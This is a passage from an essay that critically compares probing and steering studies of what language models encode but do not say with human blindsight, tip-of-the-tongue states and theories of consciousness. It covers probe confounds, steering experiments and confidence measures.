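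Researchers could test whether an answer's origin affects how the probe ranks it by adding wrong answers from the dataset, such as the names of other bus manufacturers as they appear in Wikidata. A probe that responds to style would rank these above the model's own wrong answers too. Gekhman and colleagues do not describe such a test.

One of their experiments avoids the problem because every candidate answer came from the model. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers gave an accuracy of 23.7 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for choosing the most probable sample and 21.2 per cent for always taking the most probable token. When they added the dataset's answer to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent, so most of its advantage in this experiment came from questions where the dataset, not the model, supplied the correct answer.

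Gemma had the largest gap in K, but when Gemma had generated all the candidate answers, the probe beat the most probable sample by only half a percentage point. Across the three models, the samples included a correct answer for 44.3 per cent of questions, so the probe also missed nearly half of the correct answers that the models generated.

### A probe at 97 per cent and answers at chance

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It used 80 questions about cause and effect whose text contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer is the one the text supports. In nine models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, a linear probe recovered this answer at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models' yes-no answers were right between 35 and 52.5 per cent of the time. The gap remained in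 the larger models.

Ding and Zhang trained the probe on questions that agreed with common sense and then applied it unchanged to the 80 that did not. This was a useful precaution, because a probe that had only learned what is usually true would have failed. They also ran several controls:

- The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5 per cent of the questions, so neither answer was much more common.
- The probe still scored at least 91.9 per cent at layers they had fixed in advance, so they had not simply picked a flattering layer.
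- The logit lens scored between 50 and 58.3 per cent, so intermediate layers did not yet encode the answer in the form that the output layer uses.
- When they gave each type of cause and effect a random label, a probe trained in the same way averaged between 64 and 69 per cent. It did better than 50 per cent partly because some types appeared in both training and testing, but it was still far below the real probe.

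The first control shows that the questions were balanced, but the models could still be biased. Two of the nine models answered "yes" to every question, and Mistral did so 95 per cent of the time. A model that always says "yes" will score 47.5 per cent on these questions even if its probability of "yes" is reliably higher when "yes" is correct. An AUROC based on that probability would detect the difference, but Ding and Zhang's output scores all depend on the criterion, the threshold for answering "yes". When they tried to recalibrate one model's answers to a related question, a threshold far from the usual one separated the calibration examples perfectly. They treat this as an artefact, but a gap that disappears when the threshold moves is a difference in criterion.

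The probe's score is also hard to interpret. Each question is paired with one that swaps cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the question's format. In one 28-layer model, a probe reached 98.8 per cent on the common-sense questions by layer 4, which is early for a conclusion that requires weighing evidence.

For this reason, they rest their claim mainly on a stricter set of questions, which distinguish direct causes from mere correlations and from cases where two things share a cause. In two models, both the probe and the model's own yes-no answers were right on all of these questions. So the questions that best exclude a shortcut show no gap between the probe and the answers.

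On some variations of these questions, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers, and on others it was less accurate. With terser wording, Mistral accepted correlations as causes while the probe did not. When Ding and Zhang left two kinds of question out of the probe's training, the probe scored 8.3 per cent on one of them, while the model's answers stayed at 100 per cent. They also wrote the original 80 questions in five ways. A new probe trained on each wording scored above 96 per cent, but a probe trained on one wording averaged only 67 per cent on the others.

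Even if the gap is real, it does not look much like blindsight. GY was good at forced choices but did not report awareness. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, the model fails when it must choose between "yes" and "no", and only a classifier the researchers trained does well. This is closer to Stein and colleagues' brain-scanning experiment, in which people could not tell faces from houses but their brain activity differed between the two.

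The comparison applies only to some ways of asking. Qwen2.5-7B, the one model that Ding and Zhang tested with "true" and "false", failed with those words too. But it and several other models were right between 95 and 100 per cent of the time when they chose between an arrow from the first event to the second and an arrow pointing back. The correct arrow was always option A, so a preference for A could have helped. However, Qwen2.5-7B did not always prefer A, because it scored below 40 per cent when the options were "Yes" for A and "No" for B, and A was again correct. If the result with arrows is genuine, the information reaches the output, and the gap is between two ways of asking the question.

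### What a probe may be reading

A probe will succeed if anything in the activations correlates with its training labels. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the prompt contains all the evidence needed for the answer, so a powerful enough classifier could compute the answer from any activations that preserved the text, even if the model had not computed it. Researchers use linear probes partly to limit how much the probe itself can compute.

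A question about a book's author is different, because the title does not usually reveal the name. If a probe ranks authors correctly for books that were not in the probe's training data, it must be using something the model has learned, though not necessarily who wrote each book. For example, the activations might encode only that a title and a name are both Finnish, which would be enough to rule out most other candidates.

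Probes look more accurate when the wrong answers are easy to reject. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated an influential study by Azaria and Mitchell, which had created false statements largely by swapping in random details, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. Another of its statements was "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They got the same results as the original study, with an average accuracy of 83 per cent for the best layer of Llama 2. But a probe could do well on such statements by detecting sentences to which the model assigns a low probability.

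Sentences written by a model are a harder test for probes. On 245 such sentences, a probe of the last layer had an AUROC of 0.77 but was right only 64 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers raised its threshold to about 0.89. The probe had kept much of its ability to rank true statements above false ones, but its original threshold, or criterion, was too low for these sentences. Servedio and colleagues built datasets with more plausible errors and found that probes still generalised poorly to text that models had generated.

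In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes could fail completely on a new dataset. Their probes separated true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 in 11 models. On three other datasets, probes trained on the misconceptions averaged between 0.39 and 0.66. On a fourth, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank false answers above true ones. A new probe trained on that fourth dataset reached 0.99, with a direction almost at right angles to the old one. Training probes on several datasets together helped in models with at least a billion parameters, where the probes averaged between 0.73 and 0.91 on a dataset left out of the training. The first probes had therefore learned what separated correct from wrong answers in one dataset, and only part of this applied to others.

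The advantage of probes over outputs also depended on the questions. In Qwen2-7B, verification had an AUROC of 0.48 on the misconceptions, while a classifier that used the activations had 0.93. On three ordinary sets of questions, the two were about equal, both above 0.90. A large gap may therefore arise because the questions were chosen as ones that people tend to get wrong, and a model trained on people's writing will often get them wrong too.

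Some probes predict whether a model will answer correctly before it has answered, but they may only be detecting how hard the question is. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs its layers four times on each token. Kirin applied a probe to the activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the model's chosen tokens. On a second set of problems, however, those probabilities combined with simple features of the problem did about as well as the probe.

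Kirin controlled for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem. The probe scored the right one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, so it was not using difficulty alone. But a language model that Kirin trained to make the same prediction from the 48 tokens of text did about as well. Much of the information was therefore already visible in the text.

Even the point where the probe stops reading can create a false result. In earlier versions of the work, Kirin's probe read everything before the line marked "final answer". A later check found that 56 per cent of the answers stated the correct conclusion before that line.

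### Predicting one model's success from another's activations

If a probe reads something specific to one model, another model's activations should be less useful for predicting whether the first model will answer correctly. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes were trained to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using activations at the end of the question from either that model or another. On full sets of factual and mathematical questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well.

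This may be because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. A probe can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well from signs that Gemma will succeed.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations now had a small advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When they added a fourth, larger model to the comparison, the difference in AUROC was at most 0.034, averaged over layers. The difference was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, as might happen if each model gradually retrieves different facts. They found no advantage for mathematics.

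The selection of questions exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its success. On these questions, anything that predicts the other model's success also predicts the first model's failure, so the other model's activations are misleading as well as uninformative. Still, if all the models encoded only how hard a question was, a model's own activations should predict its success no better than another model's. The result suggests that activations contain some information about what a particular model has learned.

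These probes take only the question as input, so they can indicate that a model is likely to be right but not which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues instead use a probe to rank several answers to each question. They did not test whether a probe trained on another model's activations would rank those answers equally well. If it did, that would show that the original probe was not reading anything unique to one model. It would not rule out hidden knowledge, because both models might have learned the same fact.

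### Do these activations affect the answer?

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. They can erase a direction by removing the part of the activations that lies along it. Or they can steer the model by adding to its activations:

h′ = h + a × w,

where h is the list of activations, w is a direction and a is the strength of the change.

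Ding and Zhang erased the direction that best distinguished their causal questions from the reversed versions. They measured how much a model's next-token probabilities differed within each of 30 pairs of common-sense questions. Erasing the direction reduced this difference by 96 per cent. Erasing a direction calculated from nonsense questions reduced it by 32 per cent, and erasing a random one had almost no effect. The direction therefore affects the output, but this result does not show whether erasing it made either answer less accurate.

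Cho and colleagues erased the direction that separated correct from wrong answers in five models. The AUROC for telling the two apart then fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, so the direction was necessary for detecting correct answers from the activations. They did not measure whether the models' own answers got worse, so this experiment cannot show that the models had been using the information.

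Steering gives more direct evidence. When Cho and colleagues steered Qwen2-7B along the correctness direction, its error rate fell from 56 to 52 per cent. Steering it in the opposite direction raised the rate to 61 per cent. The difference between the two rates was 9.1 percentage points, compared with less than one for a random direction, and five other models gave similar results. The correctness direction clearly had some effect on the answers, but most errors remained.

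Ding and Zhang's steering had no clear effect. When they moved the activations for questions that contradicted common sense along their direction, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. With only 80 questions, they could not have detected a change much smaller than 10 points.

They then took 42 questions that one model had answered incorrectly and, for each, replaced the entire set of activations at the last token with those from a common-sense question that the model had answered correctly. The model then got 24 of the 42 right, compared with 13 when the activations came from a random question and none when it kept its own. However, they made the swap after the last block of layers, where little remains except converting the activations into a word. The inserted activations already contained the answer to the other question, so the model would be expected to repeat that answer.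 The experiment therefore does not show that the original activations contained the correct answer.

### Why the best probe may be the wrong direction to push

The best direction for probing a model's activations can differ from the best direction for steering them. Suppose two activations contain the same random noise, and the first is also higher by 1 when a statement is true. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first activation. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises the first by only 0.71 and also lowers the second by 0.71, even though the second doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

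Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this difference in three models. They tested a range of directions between the best probe and the average difference between true and false statements, and scaled each push to have the same effect on unrelated text. The best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96, but pushing along them changed the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as pushing along the average difference. The best direction for steering was closer to the average difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and topic, which included tests on positive and negative reviews. An experimenter who steers only along a probe's direction may therefore miss an effect.

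Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, allowed for this by trying probe directions, average differences and directions they optimised to make correct answers more likely. They trained a tiny model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers to reach a target and to backtrack at dead ends. By the end of an attempt, probes could predict whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94.

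None of the directions reliably improved the answers. In one set of tests with 256 puzzles each, the best results corrected five wrong answers but spoiled three or four correct ones. Steering changed the length of the model's attempts and how often it backtracked, so the activations affected its behaviour without making it more accurate. A model this small may not be typical, but Kirin also failed to improve a larger model's answers by steering it along probe directions or giving it more passes through its layers.

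A likely reason is that activations can indicate that an answer is wrong, such as "Toronto", without indicating that the correct answer is "Ottawa". Detecting an error is enough to correct the answer to a yes-no question, but not to an open question.

Sadeghi and Becker's other experiment fits this explanation. They steered three models towards "unknown", a direction based on the difference between questions on which all six attempts had failed and those with at least one correct attempt. Steering made a model decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often when its wrong answers varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often when it kept giving the same wrong answer. On questions where the main answer was wrong but another attempt had been right, steering produced the correct answer in only 3 to 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 9 per cent for a random direction.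 Steering towards "unknown" therefore affected whether the model answered but did not help it find the right answer.

A model may still use the information when steering fails, either at another layer or in a way that no single direction can capture. Successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses the information, because steering may create activations that never occur in normal use.

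### A fair comparison

To show, for example, that Gemma encodes who makes the Volvo B58 but does not express it, researchers should use both the probe and the model's outputs to score the same list of answers to the same question. The list should include wrong answers from the dataset and the model's own errors, with several wordings of each, so that neither style nor origin identifies the correct answer.

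A fair comparison would also give the output-based scores the same training as the probe. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds as the test questions, but they used the verification scores without any training. Researchers could use the labels to train a second classifier on the outputs alone, combining an answer's probability, its length and its verification scores from several prompts. If this classifier ranked the answers as well as the probe did, the information would already be in the outputs. Fine-tuning the model to verify answers would be a weaker test, because the model might learn something new.

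The comparison should use K or AUROC and a single statistical test, as in brain imaging. Researchers also need to check how well a classifier does with random labels, or when given only the text of the question and answer. The text-only check matters most for prompts that contain all the evidence. The probe should also work on new wordings and new kinds of question, such as questions about record labels after training on questions about authors.

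To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations before the model has formed its answer. They could replace the activations for the Volvo B58 with those for another vehicle at an early layer and check whether the answer changes to that vehicle's manufacturer. They should also count how many correct answers become wrong after this change, and compare that with the number that become wrong after a random change of the same size.

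Even then, the comparison would cover only the outputs the researchers tried. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as hidden only if the probe does better than every external method, and no experiment can test them all. A different prompt might elicit the answer, as the choice between arrows apparently did for Ding and Zhang.

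## Is failing to generate an answer like failing to report awareness?

Failing to generate an answer is only partly like failing to report awareness. When a language model fails to produce "Ottawa" as the capital of Canada, the closest human equivalent is forgetting a name, not denying an experience. If someone forgets a name and then picks it out of a list, we don't usually conclude that they knew it unconsciously. The comparison with blindsight is stronger if being conscious of something means being able to report it, as many researchers assume.

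### Forgotten names

People store far more than they can retrieve at any moment. Koriat (2000) points out that someone who can't think of an acquaintance's name may remember it later, or recognise it among other names. Psychologists therefore distinguish between available information, which is stored in memory, and accessible information, which the person can retrieve now.

People can sometimes tell that they know a word they can't recall. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read definitions of 49 rare words to 56 students. Students who felt that a word was about to come back to them guessed its first letter and its number of syllables. This happened 360 times. In the 233 cases where students later identified the word they had been looking for, they had guessed its first letter correctly 57 per cent of the time. Students searching for "sampan" (a small boat used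 in China and Japan) thought of words such as "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong".

*Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) describes the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that we can or will remember something. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that it happens about once a week and that, about half the time, people recall the word while the feeling lasts. A person in this state fails to produce the word but reports, often correctly, that they know it. By contrast, GY gave correct answers while reporting no experience. The tip-of-the-tongue state is more like blindsense, in which patients correctly report feeling something but cannot say what it was.

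People who say they don't know a word at all can also have some information about it. In *What does a person in a "TOT" state know*, Koriat and Lieblich (1974) ran a similar experiment but asked for guesses from everyone who couldn't produce the word. When students had the right word on the tip of their tongue, they guessed its first letter correctly 35 per cent of the time. Those who said "don't know" got it right 10 per cent of the time. Random guessing among 26 letters would give about 4 per cent, but the students favoured letters such as S and C, which began many of the words. Based on Koriat and Lieblich's table of guesses, this overlap alone would give between 6 and 7 per cent. The small remaining advantage was statistically significant.

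These students denied knowing the word and still did better than chance, which is the closest these experiments come to blindsight. But Koriat and Lieblich suggest that the students were using general knowledge about kinds of words. For example, an unfamiliar medical term probably has more syllables than a stranger's first name. A student could make good guesses this way without ever having learned the word, so the students may have been right when they said they didn't know it.

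Koriat describes the difference between stored and retrievable information as one of "accessibility to consciousness". In this sense a forgotten name is unconscious, but so is nearly everything else a person knows, including names they could recall immediately if asked. Blindsight is more surprising because the patient's brain processes the stimulus and uses it to guide a response around the time he denies seeing it. A fact that a model has learned but does not produce may be no different from a forgotten name. The comparison with blindsight is better if a probe finds the correct answer in the activations while the model is producing a wrong one, because the information is at least present during the task.

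### Recall without recognition

People also show the opposite gap, in which they recall something they fail to recognise. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they got through the whole list twice without a mistake. In a recognition test, they then failed to identify about 10 per cent of the second words. Tulving attributed this to the first word of a pair being a better reminder than the second word itself.

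Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson found a much larger effect in 1973. People studied words together with cues, such as "water" with "whisky". Later they wrote down whatever came to mind in response to different cues, such as "lake", and often produced "water". They recognised only 24 per cent of the studied words they had produced. Like a model that rejects its own answer, they had generated the right word and then failed to recognise it. When they saw the original cues again, they recalled 63 per cent of the studied words.

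These experiments tested people's memory for a particular list. Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, tested general knowledge, which is closer to what researchers test in language models. Twenty-four students read a list of surnames and circled those they thought belonged to famous people. They then filled in surnames from clues, such as "Author of *The Last of the Mohicans*: James Fenimore". Half of the famous surnames were common, such as Cooper, and the rest were rare, such as Kierkegaard.

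Students had failed to circle 35 per cent of the common surnames they could later supply from a clue, but only 1.4 per cent of the rare ones. They circled almost the same share of the famous names in each group, and wrongly circled 15 per cent of the common names that weren't famous, compared with 5 per cent of the rare ones, so they were not being more cautious about common names.

Muter explains the difference by how many people each name can bring to mind. Most Coopers are not famous, so a student who sees the name alone may think of the wrong one. The clue leads to the novelist. Hardly anyone knows of more than one Kierkegaard. A language model could reject its own answer for a similar reason. Gemma-2-2B continued "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" but then denied that olives are fruit. "Fruit" has a botanical meaning and a narrower everyday one, and the two prompts may have favoured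 different meanings. No experiment has tested this explanation for olives, but the students' results make it reasonable to check for ambiguous words before looking for anything like missing awareness.

### Information for one task but not another

A phone book sorted by name contains the same information as one sorted by number, but only the second lets you quickly find out whose number you have. Memory can work similarly. Many people struggle to think of an English word ending in "mt", although they know "dreamt" and can spell it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use such examples to argue that to explain what someone does, we have to specify both the information they have and the conditions under which they can use it.

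They set this out in an "access table". The first two examples below are theirs, and the third applies the same idea to the models that Davidson and colleagues taught made-up facts. Jack is imaginary, but D.F. was a real patient who was very poor at describing or demonstrating the angle of a line.

| Who | Information | Can use it to | Cannot use it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | His neighbour in apartment 23-H is Beatrice Ogden | Say where Beatrice Ogden lives | Say who lives in 23-H |
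| D.F. | A slot is diagonal | Push a card into the slot | Hold up a card at the same angle |
| A language model early in training | Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari | Judge a proposed cure | Name the cure |

This account doesn't need to mention consciousness to explain Jack or the model. D.F. is different because she seemed completely unaware of the visual information that guided her hand. Yet her row in the table has the same form as Jack's. Her case looks like unconscious perception because of what she could say about her own vision, while Jack insists that he knows the name. A difference in access is therefore not enough to show a difference in awareness.

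The account also covers people whose answers conflict. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. The witness is confident both times, so it would be wrong to call them unsure. A model that reliably preferred "Toronto" in generation and "Ottawa" in verification would be similar. Any description of what it "believes" about Canada's capital would have to specify the task.

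However, an access table can fit any behaviour if it has a separate row for every question. Elga and Rayo therefore want the rows to be broad enough to give a systematic description. Such a description may be difficult to give for some models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rearranged the options in their medical test, Gemma 3 4B became much more accurate. A table that needed a new row for each order of the options would list the results without describing them systematically.

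*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses another problem, which arises because Elga and Rayo assume that the information in each row is logically coherent. Someone who can use the facts that A implies B and that B implies C should then also be able to use the fact that A implies C, but people often miss such consequences. The paper proposes instead that access depends on how a system processes its representations, so the system need not have several separate sets of beliefs.

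One of its examples, from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd, and another registers whether the second is. Together they determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine cannot act on this until someone adds a third component to combine them. A probe that computes an answer the model had not computed itself would be like that third component.

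### The case for the analogy

The argument for comparing free generation to a report of awareness starts from how researchers identify consciousness in people. Derrien and colleagues note that researchers often define a conscious representation as one the subject can report. In everyday life, saying what is there usually counts as reporting that one sees it, so someone who says "a spot just moved left" doesn't need to add that they saw it.

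Lepori and Firestone describe blindsight in similar terms, as failing an open question about a line's orientation but passing a forced choice. This description makes blindsight look very much like the gap between a model's free answers and its forced choices. They list it among cases in which people know more than they freely report. In another, people who cannot predict the path of a ball released from a swing may still put a cup in the right place to catch it.

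But some of the knowledge in such cases may be conscious and merely incomplete. In Lepori and Firestone's own experiments with garbled speech, people chose the right last word for a phrase about 68 per cent of the time. They did no worse when they played the clip just once and saw the options only afterwards. With spoken sums, they chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time. Someone who caught only the word "plus" could favour the larger of the two options, but people were still right on 68 per cent of the trials where this strategy would give the wrong answer.

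These listeners could have consciously heard a few words and been too unsure to write out the rest, so they need not have understood the speech unconsciously. Lepori and Firestone themselves point out that people describing something freely must decide what to mention and how certain to be before mentioning it.

The open question about the line also differs from the question about Canada. The patient fails it because he says there was no line, not because there are too many possible answers. A person is likely to name only a few orientations. A model that answers "Toronto" is more like a patient who confidently calls a horizontal line vertical, which is an ordinary perceptual mistake.

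In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary condition, which he called superblindsight, to separate reporting a fact from reporting an experience. A blindsight patient learns to prompt himself to guess what is in his blind field, until the correct information just comes to mind. He can then say that there is a horizontal line in front of him without being offered options or encouraged to guess. He adds that he doesn't see the line and just knows it is there.

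Block's hypothetical superblindsight patient would pass a test of free generation but still report no visual experience. Conversely, someone can consciously see a familiar face but fail to generate the name. If Block's case is possible, generating a fact and reporting an experience are different abilities.

Block used the case to distinguish phenomenal consciousness (what an experience is like) from access consciousness (the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling speech and action). In *Relating Blindsight and AI*, Bensemann, Bao and colleagues (2021) say that real blindsight patients have access without experience. Block thought these patients also lacked full access, because they could use the information only when someone asked them to guess, so he invented the superblindsight patient as an example of full access without experience.

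Free generation seems to test access, but researchers disagree about whether reports of experience test anything else. Jimenez and colleagues point out that people need access to an experience before they can put it into words. Some researchers argue that forced choices reflect phenomenal consciousness more directly than reports do, because a report requires people to evaluate their own perception.

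### Three candidates for the role of report

Three kinds of output from a model could take the place of the patient's report.

| Candidate | What it shares with the human measure | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation ("Toronto") | The content comes without a list of options | It describes Canada, not the model, and a wrong answer is not a denial |
| Confidence in a choice ("60 per cent sure") | It concerns the subject's own answer, and researchers can check it against accuracy | It concerns being right, not experiencing anything, and may reflect only how hard the question looks |
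| A statement about whether something occurred ("I noticed nothing") | It has the same form as the patient's denial, and researchers can use sham trials to measure false alarms | The event is inside the model, and the wording may come from how people write about their own minds |

Peirce and Jastrow used confidence ratings, and GY pressed commentary keys to report whether something had occurred. Both kinds of report are still used as subjective measures of awareness. There is less reason to treat free generation as one, because people can fail to produce an answer while describing their own state confidently and accurately, as they do when a word is on the tip of their tongue.

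Confidence can also differ from experience. The superblindsight patient could be highly confident about the line and still deny seeing it, while someone may clearly see an unfamiliar bird and have no confidence in the name they choose for it. A model's confidence would therefore be a useful measure of whether it can assess its own answers, but low confidence would not be equivalent to denying awareness.

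The third candidate is the closest match, although even in people a report doesn't directly record an inner state. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, point out that reports depend on memory, language, how a person categorises things and the situation in which they are asked. A report can leave out information that still affects what the person does. A model's failure to name a capital city doesn't help to show whether models make accurate statements about events in their own activations, which has to be tested separately.

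### The missing "seen" condition

Experiments on people usually compare trials on which they report seeing something with trials on which they don't. Jimenez and colleagues describe how researchers make a stimulus just strong enough for people to see it about half the time, so that the reports change while the stimulus stays the same. GY's intact field, where he could see normally, provided another comparison. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys also had an intact field, where they had learned to respond to lights they could see, so the "no light" panel had a clear meaning before the experimenters tested the blind field.

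Language models have no agreed equivalent of a seen trial. Researchers could compare questions a model answers freely with questions it gets right only in a forced choice, but this assumes that free generation is a sign of awareness, which is the point in dispute. They could instead compare trials on which a model reports noticing something with trials on which it reports noticing nothing. Researchers rely on reports to sort human trials too, but they know from their own experience what it is like to see or miss a stimulus.

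The word "blindsight" loses much of its meaning when there is no comparison condition in which the subject consciously sees the stimulus. Blindsight in humans is surprising because people normally see the things they can identify. Bensemann and colleagues assume that artificial networks can make judgments about images without any visual experience. If they are right, a network has no experience even when it labels an image correctly, so a failure to report would not show that any experience had been lost.

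Models could still be part of a more limited comparison. Thorat and Chopra look for human experiments that compare what people can do with information when they are aware of it and when they aren't. The two conditions have to be matched for how much information people have, for example by ensuring that they answer direct questions about the stimulus equally well. Otherwise, a difference might only reflect a weaker signal in the unaware condition.

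In the reviewed experiments, awareness was most clearly linked to the control of attention, with more limited evidence for a link to people's assessment of their own performance. People could still link a simple feature to its location, and retrieve it, without awareness. With models, researchers could match trials for accuracy in a forced choice, sort them by whether the model reported the relevant event, and then test whether it could use the information in another task. A difference between reported and unreported trials would be evidence about how the model's reports relate to its other abilities, but it would not show that the reported trials were conscious.

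### What a match would show

Suppose a model used some information accurately while generating reports that nothing had occurred, and neither the difficulty of the tests nor a cautious response criterion explained the difference. This would closely match the structure of blindsight. But on most accounts, people with blindsight are not conscious of the stimulus, so the match would not be a sign that the model was conscious. Its other implications would depend on the theory of consciousness.

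According to global workspace theory, a stimulus becomes conscious when it triggers widespread, sustained brain activity that makes the information available to many processes at once. Derrien and colleagues explain that blindsight fits this theory if local circuits still process the stimulus but damage stops them from triggering the wider activity. They say the theory is also compatible with patients having degraded conscious vision and a very conservative criterion for reporting it, so it does not help decide between the two accounts of GY.

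On this theory, the matching model would have information that reached some of its processes but not those that produce its statements about itself. We would expect this if the model had a workspace and a particular item failed to enter it, but also if it had no workspace at all. Researchers would therefore have to look for a workspace directly, by studying how information moves through the model. Bensemann and colleagues contrast neural networks that pass information forward to later layers with the brain, whose specialised areas send information back and forth.

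Global workspace theory also gives the most support for treating free generation as a kind of report, because being able to mention information unprompted is one sign that it is widely available. But a failure to generate an answer might mean only that the system never retrieved it. The name of Jack's neighbour is not in his workspace until he retrieves it, and his other neighbours' names are not there either while he is thinking about something else.

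Higher-order theories hold that a perception is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as having it. On this view, a blindsight patient would perceive the line without representing himself as seeing it. Derrien and colleagues mention a similar proposal, in which damage disrupts the patient's ability to monitor his own perception, making his criterion conservative and his confidence inaccurate.

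Free generation is therefore poor evidence on a higher-order theory, because "Ottawa" represents a city, not a state of the model. Confidence and statements about internal events are more relevant. Jimenez and colleagues explain that researchers often test for higher-order representation by measuring how well people judge whether their own decisions were correct. A model that matched blindsight would appear to lack the higher-order representation, at least for that information. A model that described its own states accurately would be more interesting on this theory, but researchers would still have to rule out that it was judging its answers from the outside, as another model could, instead of representing its own states.

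Some theories give reports a less important role. Recurrent processing theory holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones, whether or not the person can report it. It attributes blindsight to damage to V1, an important part of these feedback loops. On this theory, a match between a model's answers and a patient's would not be evidence about consciousness unless the model also had the right kind of feedback.

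A more sceptical view is that reports count as evidence only in beings we already know to be conscious. We take GY seriously when he says "I saw nothing" because we have good reason to believe him when he says he saw something in his intact field. A language model learns to produce both sentences from text that people wrote, so neither its claims nor its denials of awareness would count as evidence. The match would still show that the model's statements left out information it used elsewhere, but it would not be about awareness.

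Taken strictly, this view means that no report could ever help us discover consciousness in a new kind of being. Anyone who holds it also has to explain why a monkey's "no light" response should count, since nobody can ask the monkey what it means. Part of the answer is that monkeys share much of our visual system. Thorat and Chopra take a less strict position that uses this kind of reasoning. They argue that a theory must first make successful predictions in people, and that its supporters must then justify which features of human organisation should matter in a system built differently. The similarity between monkey and human brains meets much of this second requirement, whereas a language model shares the wording of our reports but not the visual system that normally underlies them.

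## Does a model's confidence track whether its answer is right?

Language models tend to express more confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, though the relationship is often weak. Some also act on this difference without being asked how sure they are. To resemble blindsight, a model would have to choose well while its confidence had little or no relationship with whether each choice was right.

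### The guessing and zero-correlation criteria

Researchers use confidence as a subjective measure because people who consciously know something can normally tell that they know it. In *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, Dienes distinguishes first-order states, which are about the world, from second-order states, which are about the person's own mind. Confidence ratings test for second-order states, which higher-order theories require for consciousness. Dienes argues that confidence is also a fair test under theories that equate consciousness with the wide availability of information, because such information should be available for judging whether one has it.

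Dienes describes two signs of unconscious knowledge:

- **The guessing criterion:** people do better than chance on the trials where they believe they are guessing.
- **The zero-correlation criterion:** people's confidence has no relationship with their accuracy.

Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence trials met the first criterion, whereas Peters and Lau found no sign of discrimination without confidence.

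Much of the evidence comes from experiments with artificial grammars. People spend a few minutes memorising strings of letters that follow hidden rules. They then typically classify about 65 per cent of new strings correctly, without being able to state the rules. In several experiments they beat chance even when they believed they were guessing. In some, they were no more confident when right than when wrong. More often, people beat chance when they believe they are guessing, but their confidence is still somewhat related to their accuracy. Dienes takes this combination as evidence of both conscious and unconscious knowledge.

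People asked to state the rules may leave out a rule they are unsure of. Confidence ratings record that uncertainty, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which rules people used. But a rating only tests whether people know that their judgment is right, and they may be sure that a string is grammatical without knowing why.

It is also hard to show that the zero-correlation criterion has been met. Dienes (2015) points out in *How Bayesian statistics are needed to determine whether mental states are unconscious* that calling a mental state unconscious often means claiming that some relationship is exactly zero, which a non-significant correlation cannot establish.

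### GY's bets

In 2007, Persaud and colleagues tested GY's confidence using *post-decision wagering*, in which he placed a stake of either 1 or 2 after each visual judgment. He bet high after only 48 per cent of his correct choices in the blind field, which the experimenters took as evidence that he was unaware of the stimuli.

*Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* challenges this conclusion. Many people dislike losing money more than they like winning the same amount, so they may bet low on an answer they trust. Changing the size of the bets was enough to change how often people bet high, and so how aware they appeared to be. How often people bet high therefore depends on their criterion for betting as well as on how well they can tell right choices from wrong ones. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) adds that the original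 statistical test could not handle bets that were only partly independent of accuracy.

Their later experiment gives a better comparison because it matched GY's accuracy on his two sides. Thorat and Chopra report that he judged whether a vertical grating was above or below a horizontal one, and then either bet money on his answer or took a 50:50 coin flip.

| | Intact field | Blind field |
|---|---|---|
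| Correct choices | 76% | 79% |
| Bets on his own choice | 66% | 69% |
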